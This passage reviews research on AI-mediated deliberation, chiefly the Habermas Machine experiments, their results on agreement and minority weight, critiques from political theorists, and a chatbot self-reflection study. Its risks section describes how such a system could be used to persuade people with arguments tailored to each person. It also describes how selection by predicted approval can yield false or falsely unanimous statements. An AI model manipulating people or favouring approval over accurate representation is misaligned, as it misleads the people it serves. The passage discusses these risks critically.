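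These projects covered many more principles than the harvest study, in wording closer to the participants' own. But the participants knew their own circumstances, so they could vote for principles that suited people like themselves. The public also did not choose how to combine the votes. The Anthropic project used Polis, which favours statements that win approval in every cluster of users. That is a sensible way to find shared principles, but it also affects how much a minority's views count, and the organisers chose it before anybody voted.

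### Several answers instead of one

A group can avoid some of these choices if it doesn't insist on a single text. In generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues developed and Boehmer and colleagues later extended, a language model helps write a short list of statements that together represent the population. A large enough minority gets its own statement, and each statement doesn't have to express common ground. In the first example, the two people who scored the statement 7 could keep it, and the person who scored it 1 could have another. This works well for reporting what a population thinks, but it's less useful to a group that has to act together, since a council can't both close a street to cars and leave it open.

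In 2025, Halpern, Micha and two colleagues proposed something similar for training, using a set of reward models instead of one. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, about 60% of the reward models should score it higher. This keeps the disagreement that a single score hides, and the developer doesn't need to know which group each rater belongs to. But the developer still has to decide which of the resulting models answers a given user.

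All these methods start from people's preferences, which Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue are a poor guide to what people value. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they argue that an AI should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected should agree on. A mediator's standards might include representing every opinion accurately, even when a misleading summary would get higher ratings. The 2022 system's statement on house prices would fail that test however the scores were combined, because it presented one participant's opinion as the whole group's. The proposal still leaves a problem of aggregation, since people can disagree about the standards too. But it makes the reasons behind people's preferences, which a ballot doesn't record, more important.

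## AI-mediated deliberation: results, risks and objections

The Habermas Machine collects people's reasons as well as their votes, and lets them object to a statement before it becomes final. Tessler and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in the UK. The method resembles a caucus in mediation, where the mediator meets each side privately and then proposes something that everyone might accept.

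### How a discussion works

Groups usually had five members, who never communicated with each other directly. They discussed three questions in about an hour, with the same steps for each:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion (65 words on average).
2. The machine writes a set of drafts, using the reward model and the Schulze method to pick the most promising ones, and participants rank them.
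3. The winning draft goes back to the group, and each person privately writes a critique of it.
4. The machine writes revised drafts from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner, and participants rank these too.
5. Participants choose between the winners of the two votes.

They also rated the position statements before and after the whole session, so the researchers could see whether anyone's views had moved.

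People vote on the drafts, so a wrong prediction does less harm than in 2022, but they can choose only among drafts the machine wrote.

### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they received training and could earn up to about 50% extra pay if the group preferred their statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This experiment had no critiques, so it compared only first attempts.

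The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators' (126 words on average, against 105), and length affected the ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, so when the paper's abstract describes the machine's statements as more "unbiased", it is probably referring to the human mediators' habit of letting their own opinions in.

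The machine's 12-point margin over trained amateurs is weak evidence of how it would compare with professionals. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on its speed, since it writes in seconds what takes a person several minutes.

The critiques helped. In three further experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later, after they had put in more work. To check this, the researchers had 245 new participants write critiques and then compare statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had been given the critiques. Groups ranked that version's statements higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

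Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute the high endorsement mainly to the simulated election, meaning the predicted rankings and the rule that combines them, in their follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, which Chadwick did not co-author. In the 2022 results on familiar topics, however, training the model that writes the drafts contributed more than the simulated election.

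### Whether people changed their minds

The researchers defined a "group agreement" score as the gap between the percentages of the group on each side of the position statement, so a group split 80/20 scores 60 and an evenly divided group scores 0. Groups scored about 8 points higher on average after using the machine. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

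When one person in a group of five switches sides, the score moves by 40 points. An average gain of 8 points is therefore equivalent to one person switching towards the majority in one of every five discussions. This modest effect is consistent with participants' reports that they moved closer to the group's opinion in 30% of rounds and did not change in 60%. Yet in two thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves.

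Tessler and colleagues also tested whether people converge just from learning what others think. They had 372 other participants read and rate each other's opinions, with no group statement. These participants' agreement score did not change, and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically reliable.

That is decent evidence that the group statements had an effect that reading opinions did not. But people in the comparison group also wrote no critiques, so they had less reason to think hard about a compromise. They couldn't answer each other either, so their task was a poor stand-in for a conversation. The effect may not depend on AI, since an exploratory analysis found that views converged by a similar amount when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement.

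### Majorities and minorities

Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method can override a minority. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much influence minorities had in practice, using a text-embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line from a text that disagreed with the position statement to one that agreed, and worked out where each opinion and group statement fell along it. They then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions must have had to place the group statement where it fell.

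Minority opinions made up 29% of the total and had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. On a line from the average minority opinion at 0 to the average majority opinion at 1, a typical first statement would be at about 0.71 and a typical revised one at about 0.64.

By this measure, the machine's statements gave minority views some weight, but the measure is rough. Positions on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed, and a statement can be at the right point on the line while leaving out the minority's reasons.

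Even with the extra weight for minorities, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in only 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues tested whether people were just giving in to repeated majority-leaning drafts, and found no reliable link between how many such drafts a group saw and how far its opinions moved. Some of the shift towards the majority may be reasonable, since the larger side may have had better arguments, but the experiment can't separate the effect of good arguments from a wish to fit in.

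### The virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected members of the public to discuss a policy question. Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies, to recruit a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement within groups rose much as it had in the earlier experiments.

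Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
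| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically reliable.

Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left, so a political lean in the language model is an obvious possible cause. Tessler and colleagues tested for one by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no reliable relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test compares groups with one another, so it could miss a lean that affected all of them about equally. A stronger check would have been to run an assembly on the same nine questions without the machine.

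The event also left out the stages in which a normal assembly gathers facts and hears from experts.

### Risks of machine-written consensus

Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that people could misuse such a system for persuasion. Someone with a fixed conclusion could have a model write many arguments for it and use the reward model to pick the one each person was most likely to accept. According to the 2026 essay by Tessler and colleagues, participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, but the system in those experiments was not being used to promote a fixed conclusion.

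The system can produce false statements even when everybody means well, because it picks drafts by predicted agreement and a mistake the whole group believes doesn't lower a draft's ranking. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the system can't check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it, and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They want any real use to be part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants, and note that such processes already use expert testimony as one safeguard.

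The 2022 team also warned that somebody could present a group statement as unanimous when it isn't. For example, one of the four participants still mildly disagreed with the winning statement on smoking in the home. Organisers could easily reduce this risk by publishing everyone's ratings next to the statement, since the procedure already collects them.

The 2022 paper mentioned an advantage for confident writers. The 2026 essay also warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would be like giving some voters a confusing ballot. It suggests showing people the models' predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes.

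All of this assumes that people write what they think. With a real decision at stake, people could exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement their way, and some might pose as dissenters because critiques gave minorities extra weight. The participants had little to gain from such tactics, so the experiments are a poor guide to how common they would be.

The 2026 essay warns that in groups much larger than five, optimising for approval may produce short, bland statements, and that people could not easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some the model had invented. It proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. People could check each stage, but a view held by one person in ten would be heavily outnumbered at most tables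 and might never get past the first stage.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some political theorists doubt that a democracy should try to produce agreement. Chantal Mouffe, for example, argues that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that a healthy democracy gives opponents legitimate ways to pursue it. On this view, a statement that everyone can accept may simply obscure whose position lost out.

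Nicolás Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) applied this criticism to the Habermas Machine and argued that its designers had misread Habermas. They named it after him because, they wrote, he proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Palomo Hernández replies that for Habermas, people need to be oriented towards agreement to argue honestly instead of trying to impose their position, but a good discussion doesn't have to end in agreement. Habermas wrote in 2022 that consensus was unattainable, and he held that any outcome must stay open to challenge.

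Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair record of where they differ, which the paper calls "settled disagreement". The 2026 essay suggests that such a statement might say the group agrees on one thing but disagrees on another. A council that had to vote the next day could use that record to concentrate on the points in dispute.

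This is a good answer about what such a system could do, but a weaker one about the system they built. That system is trained to produce statements that people endorse, so a statement that sets out a disagreement is favoured only if people prefer it to one that glosses over the disagreement. The essay describes the statements in the experiments as expressions of shared values, in the style of "We believe".

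Palomo Hernández goes too far, however, when he says that the machine has failed if it doesn't produce agreement. The procedure always produces a winning statement, no matter how much people dislike it. That is arguably worse, because a group with irreconcilable views still ends up with a text written in its name. An option to reject every draft would solve much of the problem.

### The idea of democracy behind the design

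Palomo Hernández also objects that the design favours a particular idea of democracy while appearing neutral. Its designers judge it by whether it is quick, fair and able to handle many people. They define fairness by how the machine adds up individual preferences, whereas many theorists of deliberation care more about how people form those preferences in public argument. The researchers also chose the questions in advance, with a language model's help, so participants had no control over the agenda. He concedes that this last point applies more to the experiments than to the machine, since a group could bring its own question.

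Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to citizens' assemblies in general. They argue that assemblies treat citizens as isolated individuals and bypass the parties, unions and social movements through which people with little power can gain more. AI makes it cheaper to hold more assemblies but does not address either problem. They also suspect that large technology companies develop AI tools for deliberation partly to look democratic.

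The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik made a related point in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the Habermas Machine paper. As quoted by Ball in *Critical mass*, they note that the issue's three studies of democracy are about individual behaviour, and argue that political institutions, electoral rules and the conduct of elites matter just as much for preventing democratic decline. Their argument applies to the Habermas Machine because a better group statement does not help if the people in power can ignore it.

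Some of these objections apply to any procedure. A human chair also influences the agenda, and a show of hands also reflects an idea of fairness. The simulated election at least has an explicit rule that outsiders can inspect and change. Tessler and colleagues also didn't offer the machine as a replacement for parties or parliaments. But they don't have a good answer to the question of control. Whoever trains the model affects which compromises it proposes, and the 2026 essay leaves open who should train and run such a system.

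Oleart and Palomo Hernández reported in 2025 that the Habermas Machine had been used only in experiments and that its designers did not intend to use it publicly. AI has a narrower role in some real forums, such as the online platform run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, where it helps moderate live discussions between people. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, the lab also announced a forum with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies to collect public views on AI agents. Success in moderating discussions would not validate the Habermas Machine, which writes a group's conclusions.

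Public reluctance may also limit the use of AI-mediated deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. However, they had not seen any of the AI's output, and they might feel differently after trying it.

### Deliberation without conversation

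Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call this "deliberation without citizens" because nobody has to justify a position to an opponent or respond to one. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues that much of the value of deliberation comes from the friction the machine removes. He points out that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more.

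The privacy was deliberate. In a meeting, the loudest people can dominate and others may hide unpopular opinions, whereas the machine gives each person the same space and an equal vote. Tessler and colleagues accept that this loses body language and the chance to build relationships. Participants still encountered other people's ideas in the group statements, and according to the 2026 essay, many said they had learned about other views. But reading a summary of an opponent's argument is different from having to answer it. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that taking part in a discussion probably changes people more than being exposed to someone else's discussion.

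There is no direct comparison between groups that use the machine and groups that talk. How much the lost conversation matters also depends on the purpose. Neighbours who have to live together after a dispute need some trust in each other, but a ministry that wants to know which version of a policy most people could accept may need only the text.

### Helping people think before they talk

A more recent experiment from Google DeepMind and MIT used AI only to prepare people for group discussions, which they then held without it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,173 people in the US for 391 discussions and reported the results in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Bakker is a co-author, but Chadwick is not. The groups discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, and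 ending federal funding for public broadcasting.

Participants read a short briefing and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew as opposed to assumed, and how someone on the other side might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and not to push them to change their minds. Others answered much the same questions in writing, on their own. The rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy by text chat in groups of three.

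The researchers scored the chats with the Discourse Quality Index, a standard measure that covers how well people justify their claims, whether they respect counterarguments and whether they try to build consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had reflected alone, which did not score detectably higher than the video groups.

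The benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the advantage over the video was 0.38. That makes sense, because a group that already agrees has few counterarguments to respect.

Gemma 4, the language model that ran the chatbot, also did the scoring, so its scores might favour the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked these scores against those of another Google model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and report good agreement. Human scoring of whole discussions would be more convincing.

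The experiment is also relevant to Sætra's complaint, because it measured how people felt about their opponents. Participants who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for the other side, and a slightly better understanding of its reasons, than those who had reflected alone. Most of these differences had faded by the end of the group discussion, perhaps because talking to real opponents had a similar effect on everyone.

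The chatbot made people change their minds earlier, but not more overall. Before the discussion, 30% of those who used it changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed in all three conditions, including the one with no reflection. Ordinary conversation can therefore bring people closer without a machine to write their conclusions, whereas reading each other's opinions had not brought people closer in the UK study. The two studies used different measures and populations, so they don't show which method works better.

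The two systems also do different jobs. Li and colleagues' chatbot improves a discussion but doesn't produce an agreed text, so a group could use it first and then use the Habermas Machine to produce one. Both systems take up people's time, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main limit on mediated deliberation, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would save that time but take citizens even further out of the exchange.
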